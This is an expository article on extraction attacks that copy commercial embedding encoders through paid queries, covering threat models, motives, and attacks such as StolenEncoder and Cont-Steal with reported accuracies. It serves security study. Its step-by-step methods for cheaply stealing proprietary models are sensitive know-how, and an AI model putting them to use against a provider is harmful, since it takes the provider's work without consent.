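# Extraction attacks on embedding services and self-supervised encoders

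## What embedding services sell and what an attacker wants

An extraction attack on an embedding service is an attempt to copy the service's machine-learning model using only the outputs that any paying customer receives. The model is an *encoder*, which takes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and returns a vector called the input's *embedding*. The vector is an ordered list of numbers, usually several hundred or several thousand long. A provider such as OpenAI or Google keeps the encoder on its own machines and charges for each input. The attacker collects pairs of inputs and embeddings and trains a second encoder on them to do the same job.

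### What embeddings are good for

Embeddings are useful for comparing inputs, because a good encoder gives similar vectors to inputs with similar meaning. The individual numbers in an embedding mean little to a human reader. The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

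Search is the standard use of text embeddings. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* demonstrates a search of 1,000 Amazon food reviews. A program sends each review to the service once and stores the returned vector, which has 1,536 numbers for the smaller of OpenAI's two current models and 3,072 for the larger. When someone searches for "delicious beans", the program gets an embedding of the query, computes its cosine similarity with every stored vector, and returns the three reviews with the highest scores. A review can rank first without containing either word. The stored vectors form an *index*, which a company with millions of documents pays to build before the first search.

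Suppose a customer wants to sort photographs into categories and has some labeled examples. The customer fetches embeddings for the labeled photographs and trains a linear classifier on them. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding for each category and picks the category with the largest sum. Training changes only these weights, not the encoder. Researchers call this a *linear probe* and use it to grade encoders, because such a simple classifier can succeed only if the embeddings already separate the categories. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, trained an encoder without labels and tested it with a linear probe on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The probe classified 76.5% of the test images correctly, which matched a standard network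 trained with labels from start to finish.

Sorting photographs and searching reviews are both *downstream tasks*, the jobs for which customers buy embeddings.

### Training an encoder without labels

An encoder can learn to separate dogs from teapots without labels through self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data itself. Chen and colleagues' method, SimCLR, starts with a batch of photographs and makes two altered versions of each by cropping at random, distorting the colors and blurring. The encoder turns each version into an embedding, and a small network called the projection head maps that embedding to a shorter vector. Training adjusts both networks so that two versions of the same photograph get similar vectors and versions of different photographs get dissimilar ones. In a batch of 8,192 photographs, each version has one match and 16,382 non-matches.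 After training, the researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

The choice of alterations matters. Two crops of one photograph tend to share their colors, so a network trained with cropping alone could match them by color rather than by what they depict. Distorting the colors as well prevents this.

OpenAI's CLIP is trained on images and text found together on the web, so it needs no artificial pairs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million of these pairs and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, giving more than a billion possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raised the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lowered that of the rest.

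Sentence encoders are trained the same way, on pairs of texts that belong together. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI started from GPT language models and treated neighboring pieces of text on the internet as pairs. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) at Microsoft filtered their pairs more selectively. For their encoder, E5, they mined 1.3 billion pairs, including Reddit posts with comments and Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers. They trained a first model on this noisy collection, used it to rank each pair against a million random passages, and kept only the pairs that ranked in the top two, about 270 million. A second round of training on smaller, labeled datasets improved the results further, so the final model is only roughly "self-supervised".

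All these methods share a training objective, the *contrastive loss*, and mostly in the form called InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. For pair number *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, it reads

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(q_i, p_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(q_i, p_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for one half of the pair, say a question, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for the other half, its answer. The sum in the denominator runs over all *N* answers in the batch, including the right one. "Sim" is cosine similarity, and the temperature *τ* is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right answer from the *N* options. The loss is zero when this probability is 1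 and grows as it falls. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

Wang and colleagues set the temperature *τ* to 0.01, which gives an answer with similarity 0.8 about 22,000 times the weight of an answer with similarity 0.7. An encoder that scored all candidates equally in a batch of 32,768 would have a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of the batch size.

Training with large batches and large datasets is expensive. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP took 432 hours to train on 592 graphics processors. E5's largest version was much cheaper, taking two days on 64 graphics processors, but its training started from a language model that someone else had already paid to train.

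### The service and its providers

An embedding service recovers such costs by selling embeddings one at a time. Liu and colleagues contrast it with older classifier services, which return a fixed type of prediction for each input, such as its category. An embedding service returns vectors that the customer can use to build any number of classifiers or search engines.

OpenAI, Google, Cohere and MongoDB sell embeddings in late 2026. On its page for *text-embedding-3-large*, OpenAI still calls the model its most capable for embeddings and lists a price of $0.13 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 800 tokens a page, a million pages cost about $104. Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, announced Google's current model, which uses a single embedding space for text, images, video, audio and documents. It became generally available in April 2026, according to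 Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2*. Cohere's *Embed 5* followed in September in two tiers, the cheaper at $0.08 per million tokens. MongoDB offers the Voyage 4 series. Microsoft joined in November with a model for text and images that Modi (2026), in *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*, presented as strong on charts, tables and scanned pages. Xie (2026), in *OpenEmbed*, also lists Amazon and ByteDance among the companies that offer their leading models only through an interface, and Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA among those that let anyone download theirs.

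### What the attacker can do, and why they would

A *threat model* states what an attacker knows and can do. Here the attacker is a customer who chooses a *query set*, sends it to the service and receives one embedding per input. They never see the weights of the *target encoder*, its inner layers or the projection head from its training. Queries cost money, so fewer is better. Collecting embeddings in bulk is ordinary, since companies do it to index their archives. OpenAI tells customers that they own the embeddings they receive.

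Experiments differ in what else the attacker knows. If the attacker does not know the target encoder's architecture (the layout of its network), Liu and colleagues have them pick a capable one. The same group tests three kinds of query set: part of the target's own training data, fresh data of the same kind, and data of a different kind. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) also considers attackers who know the target's loss function and the alterations made to its training data. Commercial providers publish little of this, so results for attackers who lack this knowledge bear most directly on real services. Assuming that the attacker knows nothing would be too strong, though, because if a provider trained on public web pages, the attacker can collect such pages too.

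The most obvious motive is to avoid fees. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on the image service Clarifai, copying the encoder cost $16, while the embeddings for four downstream tasks cost $931.60. At current prices for text embeddings, an attacker saves little unless it needs an enormous number of them, and resale looks more profitable because the attacker can open a rival service without having paid to train the encoder.

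Privacy can also be a motive. Every query sends the provider a document, so a hospital or law firm might prefer an encoder that runs on its own machines. It would still have to send queries to copy the provider's encoder, but those could consist of public text.

Other attackers want the copy only as a tool for further attacks. Dziedzic and colleagues mention extracting private training data and constructing *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model produce wrong outputs. Both are easier to prepare on a model the attacker can inspect and query without limit.

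### Two kinds of copy

These motives call for different copies. Someone who wants to save on fees for a new project needs a *surrogate encoder* (the attacker's copy) that works as well as the target for building classifiers and search engines. Someone who already has a large index of the target's vectors also needs the surrogate's vectors to be interchangeable with them, so that both can be used in one index. Dziedzic and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from work on classifiers, between matching a model's accuracy on a task and making a high-fidelity copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines *fidelity* generally as how closely a copy matches its target.

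A surrogate can be useful without being interchangeable with the target. Suppose it returns the target's embeddings after multiplying each by the same rotation matrix *Q*. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so (*Qu*)·(*Qv*) = *u*·*v*, and a search among rotated vectors gives the same results in the same order. A linear probe does equally well, because its weights can be rotated too. But rotated vectors can't be meaningfully compared with unrotated ones. Under a random rotation in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine similarity between *u* and *Qu* typically lies within a few hundredths of zero. A surrogate that returned exactly the target's vectors would be as useful as the target, because every downstream result would be the same.

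Providers advertise interchangeable vectors as a selling point. According to MongoDB's *The Voyage 4 series now available*, earlier generations required customers to embed documents and queries with the same model, but the Voyage 4 models share an embedding space, so a customer can index with the large model and search with the light one. Cohere offers the same for the two tiers of Embed 5. Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that NVIDIA's model handles document images while preserving its predecessor's text embeddings, so existing text indexes remain usable. An attacker with a surrogate model that produces interchangeable vectors could search an existing index without the provider's consent and without paying for another query.

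To measure usefulness with a linear probe, researchers train one classifier on the target's embeddings and another on the surrogate's, with the same labeled examples, and compare their accuracy on new inputs. A much smaller encoder can still score well on this test. When Neelakantan and colleagues probed their own encoders on seven text-classification tasks, the smallest, with 300 million parameters, averaged 88.4%, and the largest, with 175 billion, averaged 91.8%. A surrogate that scores only three points below its target may therefore be a much weaker encoder.

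The common score for search is nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the first ten results adds its credit divided by log₂(rank + 1). The total is divided by the highest total any ordering could reach, then multiplied by 100. With a single relevant document, first place scores 100, third place 50 and eleventh place 0. Wang and colleagues report averages over 15 datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests. BM25, a classic keyword method, scores 41.7, and the largest E5 scores 50.0 after its second round of training, so the gap between keyword matching and a good 2022 encoder can be about eight points.

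Testing whether the surrogate and target are interchangeable requires comparing their vectors directly. The researcher feeds the same new inputs to both encoders and averages the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each input. Wang and colleagues caution that absolute similarity scores are hard to interpret. An average of 0.9, for example, would be unimpressive if the target's vectors for unrelated texts already scored 0.8 with one another. A more practical check is to index documents with the target, embed queries with the surrogate, and compute nDCG@10 on the retrieval results.

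### From classifiers to encoders

Researchers had been copying classifiers through their paid interfaces since at least 2016. The attacker sends unlabeled inputs, treats the answers as labels and trains a classifier on them. In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues and Liu and colleagues applied this procedure to self-supervised encoders, using vectors in place of labels. Liu and colleagues describe their attack as the first of its kind. The attacks needed a different loss function, because one that compares labels does not suit vectors, and Liu and colleagues found that classifier attacks with only minor adaptation produced weaker copies. Dziedzic and colleagues examined five classifier defenses and judged them inadequate for encoders, partly because some of them rely on labels and partly because an encoder returns much more information per query. A common SimCLR model returns 2,048 numbers per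 image, while a classifier returns a single label or a short list of scores.

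## Why an embedding gives away more than a label

Each label from a classifier that sorts photographs into ten categories carries at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. A SimCLR embedding of 2,048 numbers, at 32 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits, nearly 20,000 times as many.

Both figures are upper bounds. A label carries the full 3.3 bits only if all ten answers are equally likely beforehand, and an attacker who could have guessed "cat" learns little when the service returns it. The embedding's figure is a much looser bound, because the last binary digits of each number mostly reflect rounding in the arithmetic, and a number that the attacker could predict from the others adds no information.

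Embeddings are very predictable in this sense. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that keeping only the first quarter of an embedding's numbers hardly hurt performance on classification, clustering, search or similarity tasks. For classification and clustering, less than 0.5% of the original length was nearly enough, or about 15 numbers in a vector of 3,072.

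A related measure is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally. A circle drawn on paper has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though each point on it has two coordinates. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimates values of about 10 to 30 for three older collections of word embeddings, each with 300 numbers per word. Those collections hold one fixed vector per word, so these estimates may not apply to the encoders that providers now sell. But an embedding that varied in only 20 directions, with 8 meaningful bits in each, would still carry 160 bits, as much information as 48 labels.

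The number of bits in each answer doesn't determine how many queries an attack needs. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that log₂ of the number of classes limits the bits one label can carry, but is not by itself a bound on recovering the model. The number of queries needed depends on how the answers constrain the model's function, which is easiest to see when that function is linear.

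### A linear example

Suppose the service computes *f(x)* = *Wx*, where *x* is a list of *n* numbers and *W* is a secret matrix with *d* rows and *n* columns. An input with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else returns the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second position returns the second column, so *n* queries reveal the whole matrix. Any *n* linearly independent inputs work as well. If the attacker writes the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the answers as the columns of *Y*, then *Y* = *WX* and

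$$W = YX^{-1}$$

The number of queries needed doesn't depend on *d*. With *n* = 1,000, an attacker can use 1,000 queries to recover 1,000 secret weights from a service that returns one number, or 2,048,000 weights from a service that returns 2,048 numbers. The longer vector reveals more of the function per query because each query supplies *d* equations instead of one.

Suppose *W* has a single row *w*, and the service reports only whether *w*·*x* is positive. The attacker can take one input that gets a yes and one that gets a no, test the midpoint, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat. Each query halves the interval, so finding one point on the boundary to 16 binary digits takes 16 queries. About 1,000 such points determine the direction of *w*, so the attack takes roughly 16,000 queries. The length of *w* stays unknown because doubling every weight doesn't change any answer.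 No method can do much better at this precision, since *q* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> possibilities. By the same reasoning, recovering the matrix with 2,048 rows from yes-or-no answers would take at least 33 million queries.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They attacked logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability with a fixed formula. Inverting the formula turns each returned probability into a linear equation, so *n* + 1 queries are enough to recover a model with *n* inputs. The attack needed 41 queries on average when the service returned probabilities, and about 2,050 when it returned only the class. Answers with more probabilities also helped the attacker; for a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries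 produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs.

The same algebra works on the last layer of much larger models. A language model ends by multiplying a hidden vector of *h* numbers by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The attacker sees neither the vector nor the matrix, but all the score vectors lie in a space of only *h* dimensions, so once the attacker has *h* independent score vectors, every new one is a linear combination of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the final matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to an unknown linear transformation, for under $20. The attack also revealed the models' hidden widths, 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

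### What does not carry over to deep networks

The result above holds for a single matrix, but an encoder stacks many of them with nonlinear functions in between. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes how this divides the inputs into regions, inside each of which the network follows a single linear formula plus a constant. An attacker who knew where a region lay could recover its formula from *n* + 1 suitable queries. But the formula changes at the region's border, and a deep network can have an enormous number of regions.

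In the worst case, long numerical answers hardly help an attacker. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) constructs small two-layer networks that return zero for almost every input. To make an exact copy, an attacker has to find the rare inputs that give a different answer. For a network of width 3*k* with 8-bit pixel inputs, this takes on the order of 256<sup>*k*</sup> queries, or about 10<sup>24</sup> when *k* = 10. Nobody trains an encoder to behave like this, but the construction shows that *n* queries, or any modest multiple of *n*, won't suffice for every network.

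Some weights can't be recovered. In a toy model from Khilar's *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), the inputs to one layer varied in only 8 of 64 directions, and 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change freely without altering any output. A copy with different weights but identical outputs is still just as valuable to a thief.

Recovering weights from labels alone is even harder. Ito and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it on trained deep ReLU networks, which had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) adds that a unit that is almost always active can block such attacks, and that finding an input that makes it inactive gets exponentially harder with depth.

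Attackers of real encoders therefore train a copy to imitate the outputs instead of solving for the weights, and accept that the copy will be approximate. More detailed outputs still help, at least on small networks. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement when they trained the copy on probabilities. When they used labels, they reached 99.16% with 108,200 queries.

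*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) gives theoretical support for the idea that richer outputs give away more than labels. It analyzes a student that learns from a teacher over a finite set of *S* inputs and *A* possible answers. If the teacher gives one answer per query, the student's error after *n* queries shrinks like √(*SA*/*n*). If the teacher gives the probabilities of all the answers, the error shrinks like *S*/*n*. Halving the error then takes twice as many queries instead of four times as many, and the number of possible answers no longer matters. The theorem is about probabilities, not embeddings, so it doesn't predict the size of the gap for an encoder.

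### Copies trained on embeddings and on labels

Dziedzic and colleagues tested that gap directly. Their target was a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and it returned 512 numbers per image. They trained one copy on its embeddings. For the comparison they added a final layer to the same encoder, turning it into a CIFAR10 classifier, and trained another copy on the labels. They then fitted a linear probe to each copy for three tasks: CIFAR10 itself, STL10 (another set of photographs in ten categories) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). The probes' accuracies, in percent, were:

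| Encoder | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Copy trained on embeddings | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Copy trained on labels | 66.9 | 56.0 | 38.1 |

The copy trained on embeddings came within 3.5 points of the target on both sets of photographs and beat it on house numbers. The copy trained on labels trailed the other copy by 8.6 points on each set of photographs and by 31.5 on house numbers. A copy can beat its target on a task because it is a different encoder, and its training doesn't force it to be worse at everything.

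The 31.5-point gap on house numbers overstates the advantage of embeddings, because the label service discards most of the information the digit task needs. Its final layer reduces the embedding's 512 numbers to ten weighted sums, one per category, and the service returns the name of the category with the largest sum. The embedding can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any of those sums. If the difference between a 3 and an 8 lies mostly in those directions, the labels will barely reflect it, however many the attacker collects. A digit classifier would have leaked more about digits, so the gap reflects what the label service was built to classify as well as its output format.

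The CIFAR10 column gives the fairest comparison because the labels were made for that task. STL10 is nearly as fair because it shares nine of its ten categories with CIFAR10. These results suggest that the advantage of embeddings over labels is closer to 9 points than to 30, though they cover only one small encoder and one attack.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison in *Can't Steal?* and scored the copies on CIFAR10 itself. They measured *agreement*, the share of test images that the copy and the target put in the same category. When the attacker sent CIFAR10 images as queries, copying embeddings gave an agreement of 0.785 and copying labels gave 0.712. When the attacker sent images of house numbers, embeddings gave 0.507 and labels gave 0.192, only somewhat above the 0.1 or so expected from random guessing. Labels probably did so poorly there because the target has to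 assign every digit to a category such as cat or truck, which reveals little about how it distinguishes cats from trucks.

A copy trained on all ten probabilities, rather than just the label, was still less accurate than one trained on embeddings. With STL10 images as queries, the copy trained on probabilities classified 35.9% of CIFAR10 images correctly, and the copy trained on embeddings classified 50.0% correctly.

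This experiment also has a flaw. To score a copied encoder, Sha and colleagues had to train a linear layer on top of it with labeled images from the task. A copied classifier already has a final layer and apparently didn't get this extra training, which probably accounts for part of the gap when the queries were house numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues did give their label-trained copies a new linear layer, which raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.9% on CIFAR10 and from 32.1% to 38.1% on house numbers, so the extra training does not account for their result.

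### A copy can be useful in different coordinates

Imitating 512 or 2,048 numbers sounds much harder than imitating one label, but as with the rotated copy described earlier, the numbers themselves often don't need to match. Linear probes tolerate more than a rotation. Suppose the copy returns *Az* wherever the target returns *z*, and *A* is any invertible matrix, which may stretch some directions and squeeze others. A classifier that computes *w*·*z* on the target's embedding can compute the same number on the copy's, because

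$$w \cdot z = (A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Az)$$

Every linear classifier on the target's embeddings therefore has an equivalent on the copy's, with different weights. Training will find those weights easily unless *A* shrinks some directions almost to zero. The ten-category layer in the experiment above is also a linear map, but it isn't invertible, so no choice of weights can recover the information it discards.

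A stolen encoder can rank search results differently from the original if its embeddings differ by a linear transformation. Suppose a query is (0.6, 0.8) and two documents are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarities with the query are 0.6 and 0.8, so the second document ranks first. If the copy triples the first coordinate of every vector, the similarities become 0.91 and 0.41 and the order flips. *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (2023) notes that a linear probe absorbs a linear transformation, while methods that look up nearest neighbors may give different results. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a stolen encoder will work well for search.

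The coordinates are partly an accident of training. Researchers on *identifiability* study how far the data and the training objective determine what an encoder learns. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a large family of models, two encoders trained with unlimited data and computing power would differ only by a linear transformation. In its experiments, real encoders came closer to this as the models and datasets grew. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, encoders trained with any of several contrastive losses recover the hidden factors that generated the data, up to a linear transformation and a constant shift. A stronger 2021 theorem for InfoNCE, summarized in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), narrows the possible differences to rotations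 and reflections, which preserve search results. These results assume ideal training, and a copy made from a limited query set may differ from its target in ways that no linear map can correct.

The usual accuracy tests don't show which kind of difference a copy has. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* that a single downstream task reduces a long embedding to one label, and that the score depends on the choice of task and how the researcher trains the classifier. They propose estimating the mutual information between the two encoders' outputs, which measures how much one embedding tells you about the other. Their score still works when someone shuffles the numbers in the copy's embeddings or applies a linear transformation to them.

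If a copy differs from its target only by a linear map, the attacker can recover that map with the method from the linear example, using the copy's embeddings as inputs and the target's as answers. For vectors of 2,048 numbers, 2,048 independent pairs determine the map. Real copies fit only approximately, so the attacker would use more pairs and take the best fit. Defenses that give each customer a differently transformed space also rely on linearity, since an honest customer's results can survive the transformation.

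## Training a copy of an image encoder

The simplest attack on an image encoder begins with a query set of unlabeled photographs. The attacker sends each one to the service and stores the embedding it returns. The attacker then trains a new network, the surrogate, from random weights to produce the stored embedding for each photograph. Training passes through the whole set many times, often 100, in small batches. For each batch, the training program computes the surrogate's embeddings, measures their distance from the stored ones and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Training uses only the stored embeddings, so the attacker queries the service just once per photograph.

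Write *f<sub>t</sub>* for the target encoder, *f<sub>s</sub>* for the surrogate, *D* for the query set and *d* for a measure of distance between two vectors. Training lowers the average distance

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

This works badly with a small query set. Liu and colleagues used 2,500 ImageNet photographs as queries to copy a SimCLR encoder trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR10. To test the copy, they trained a small classifier on its embeddings to distinguish the 43 kinds of traffic sign in the GTSRB dataset. The classifier recognized 80.67% of the test images from the target's embeddings but only 51.50% from the copy's. The copy had about 21 million weights, too many to determine from 2,500 examples.

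### Getting more out of each query

Liu and colleagues' StolenEncoder attack gets more training images from its query set by altering the photographs, much as SimCLR does. On each pass through the data, the attacker flips some photographs, shifts their colors or turns them gray, so the surrogate keeps training on new images. Sending the altered versions to the service to get their embeddings would take many more queries. With 2,500 photographs and 100 passes, it would add 250,000 queries to the original 2,500.

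StolenEncoder avoids these extra queries by exploiting the way the target learned. Contrastive training pushes an encoder to give similar embeddings to a photograph and its altered versions, so the attacker can use the original's stored embedding as the answer for all of them. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \Big[ d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_t(x), f_s(\mathcal{A}(x))\big) \Big]$$

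Here 𝒜(*x*) is a randomly altered version of *x*, different on each pass, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. Liu and colleagues set it to 20, so the altered versions dominate. The target appears only as *f<sub>t</sub>(x)*, which the attacker already has. On the traffic signs, the variants compared as follows:

| Method | Queries | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | – | 80.67 |
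| Plain matching | 2,500 | 51.50 |
| Training locally, without theft | 0 | 71.40 |
| Altered versions, each sent to the service | 252,500 | 79.11 |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.17 |

Reusing the embeddings cost nothing in accuracy and saved 99% of the queries.

The most informative row is the local baseline, for which Liu and colleagues ran SimCLR on the same 2,500 photographs without contacting the service. The resulting encoder beat plain matching by 20 points, and StolenEncoder beat that encoder by another 7.8. The researchers summarize their results as the copy's accuracy divided by the target's, which is 98% here. The locally trained encoder reaches 89% by the same measure.

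Even this baseline probably makes the attack look better than it should, because unlabeled photographs are free and someone training locally could use far more than 2,500. The attack's advantage was 11.3 points with 1,500 photographs and 7.8 with 2,500, which suggests that it shrinks as the local data grows. The researchers didn't test how far it would shrink with a million photographs, which is what a would-be thief would want to know.

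The attacker doesn't need to know much about the target. Copies made with ImageNet photographs did as well as copies made with the target's own training images (79.43% against 78.81%). Knowing the contrastive method or image augmentations used to train the target also made little difference.

The query set does have to be varied. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, copied a CIFAR10 encoder using several sets of 2,500 images and tested the copies on CIFAR10. The copy scored 81.3% with queries from CIFAR10 and 79.4% with a mixed sample of 200 kinds of object, but only 63.6% with images of house numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues also queried a CIFAR10 encoder with house numbers and found that more queries partly made up for the poor match. Their copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 38.6% with 1,000 queries to 71.8% with 50,000, compared with 79.0% for the target.

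### Which loss to train with

The attack that Dziedzic and colleagues call direct extraction needs no altered photographs. They focused on the loss and compared three main choices. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences, number by number, between the surrogate's and the target's embeddings of a photograph. InfoNCE, the loss described earlier for training encoders, trains the surrogate to make its embedding of a photograph more similar to the target's embedding of that photograph than to the target's embeddings of the others in the batch. Soft nearest neighbors (SoftNN) makes the same sort of comparison using distances.

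With 9,000 queries to a CIFAR10 encoder, the three losses gave similar accuracy on CIFAR10, at 75.5% for MSE and InfoNCE and 76.9% for SoftNN. Accuracy on house numbers varied more, at 58.8% for MSE, 69.6% for InfoNCE and 67.3% for SoftNN. When the target was trained on house numbers instead, SoftNN did worse than MSE, and InfoNCE did best on all three tasks.

MSE compares best with InfoNCE when queries are scarce. In the house-number experiment above, 1,000 queries gave 43.4% with MSE and 38.6% with InfoNCE. At 10,000 queries the two tied at 59.3%. MSE improved little after that, reaching 61.6% at 50,000 queries, ten points behind InfoNCE.

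The researchers also tested whether it helps an attacker to know about the projection head, the small network that the provider discards after training. Rebuilding the head first and copying through it gave 59.9% on CIFAR10, well below the 76.9% of direct extraction. An attacker with access to the real head's outputs got 75.6%, also below direct extraction, so keeping the head secret protects very little.

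The best loss function differs between studies. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both copied a CIFAR10 encoder and tested the copy on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues got 79.4% with Euclidean distance and 61.1% with cosine distance, and argued that cosine distance fails because it ignores the lengths of the vectors. Wu and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with 55.5% for cosine similarity and 32.8% for MSE. The two groups used different surrogates, loss weights and classifiers, and any of these could explain the reversal. A failed attack that used only one loss is weak evidence that an encoder is safe, since an attacker can store the embeddings once and try several losses.

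The same caution applies to the choice of task. Dziedzic and colleagues attacked a public encoder trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet training photographs as the queries, and tested the copies on several tasks. Fashion-MNIST consists of small gray pictures of clothing in ten categories, and CIFAR100 of small color photographs in 100 categories. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Encoder | Queries | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | STL10 | CIFAR100 |
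|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 91.9 | 90.3 | 94.9 | 71.5 |
| InfoNCE copy | 50,000 | 88.5 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 35.1 |
| InfoNCE copy | 200,000 | 90.5 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 53.4 |
| InfoNCE copy | 250,000 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 |
| MSE copy | 200,000 | 87.6 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 22.6 |

Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, barely differs between good and bad copies. The best copies are less than two points behind the target on it, while on CIFAR100 the copy made with 250,000 queries is more than 14 points behind. The MSE copy is a poor encoder, with less than a third of the target's accuracy on CIFAR100, but it still classifies 87.6% of the clothing images correctly.

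The conditions also favored the attacker, whose 250,000 queries came from the target's own training set and made up about a fifth of it. The copy's accuracy on CIFAR100 was still rising at that point, so more queries might have narrowed the gap further, at a higher price.

### Cont-Steal and the price of fresh queries

Cont-Steal, by Sha and colleagues, combines altered photographs with a contrastive loss. For each photograph *i* in a batch of *N*, the attacker makes two altered versions, sends one to the service and gives the other to the surrogate. Call the target's embedding *t<sub>i</sub>* and the surrogate's *s<sub>i</sub>*. The loss for photograph *i* is

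$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_k)/\tau\right)+\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau\right)}$$

This would be InfoNCE without the last sum, which also pushes the surrogate's embedding of one photograph away from its embeddings of the others. In a batch of 128, each embedding has one match and 254 non-matches. Sha and colleagues argue that plain matching wastes information because it handles each photograph in isolation, whereas the other embeddings in the batch can help determine where a new one belongs.

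In the researchers' tests, Cont-Steal's gain over plain matching was largest when the attacker's photographs differed from the target's training data. They copied a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 and measured the copy's agreement with it on CIFAR10 test images. With CIFAR10 photographs as queries, agreement was 0.785 for plain matching and 0.845 for Cont-Steal. With STL10 photographs, it was 0.499 for plain matching and 0.829 for Cont-Steal.

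Most of that second gain doesn't depend on Cont-Steal's particular loss. In the same comparison with STL10 photographs, StolenEncoder reached 0.766 and InfoNCE 0.806, so altering the photographs and reusing the stored embeddings was enough to produce about four fifths of the improvement.

Sha and colleagues attribute a larger effect than this to the last sum in their loss. According to their text, removing it from an attack on another encoder cut agreement from 0.817 to 0.314. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.806 for InfoNCE, which also lacks the sum. Their results table, however, labels the removed part as the sum over the target's embeddings, and such a large drop would be much less surprising if that label is right.

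A contrastive loss has a drawback for an attacker who wants an exact copy, because matching the target's vectors exactly does not generally minimize the loss. Suppose a batch contains two photographs of similar cats, and the target gives them nearly the same embedding. The loss still penalizes similarity between the surrogate's embedding of one cat and the target's embedding of the other. This may be harmless or even useful for building classifiers, but it makes the surrogate's vectors less interchangeable with the target's.

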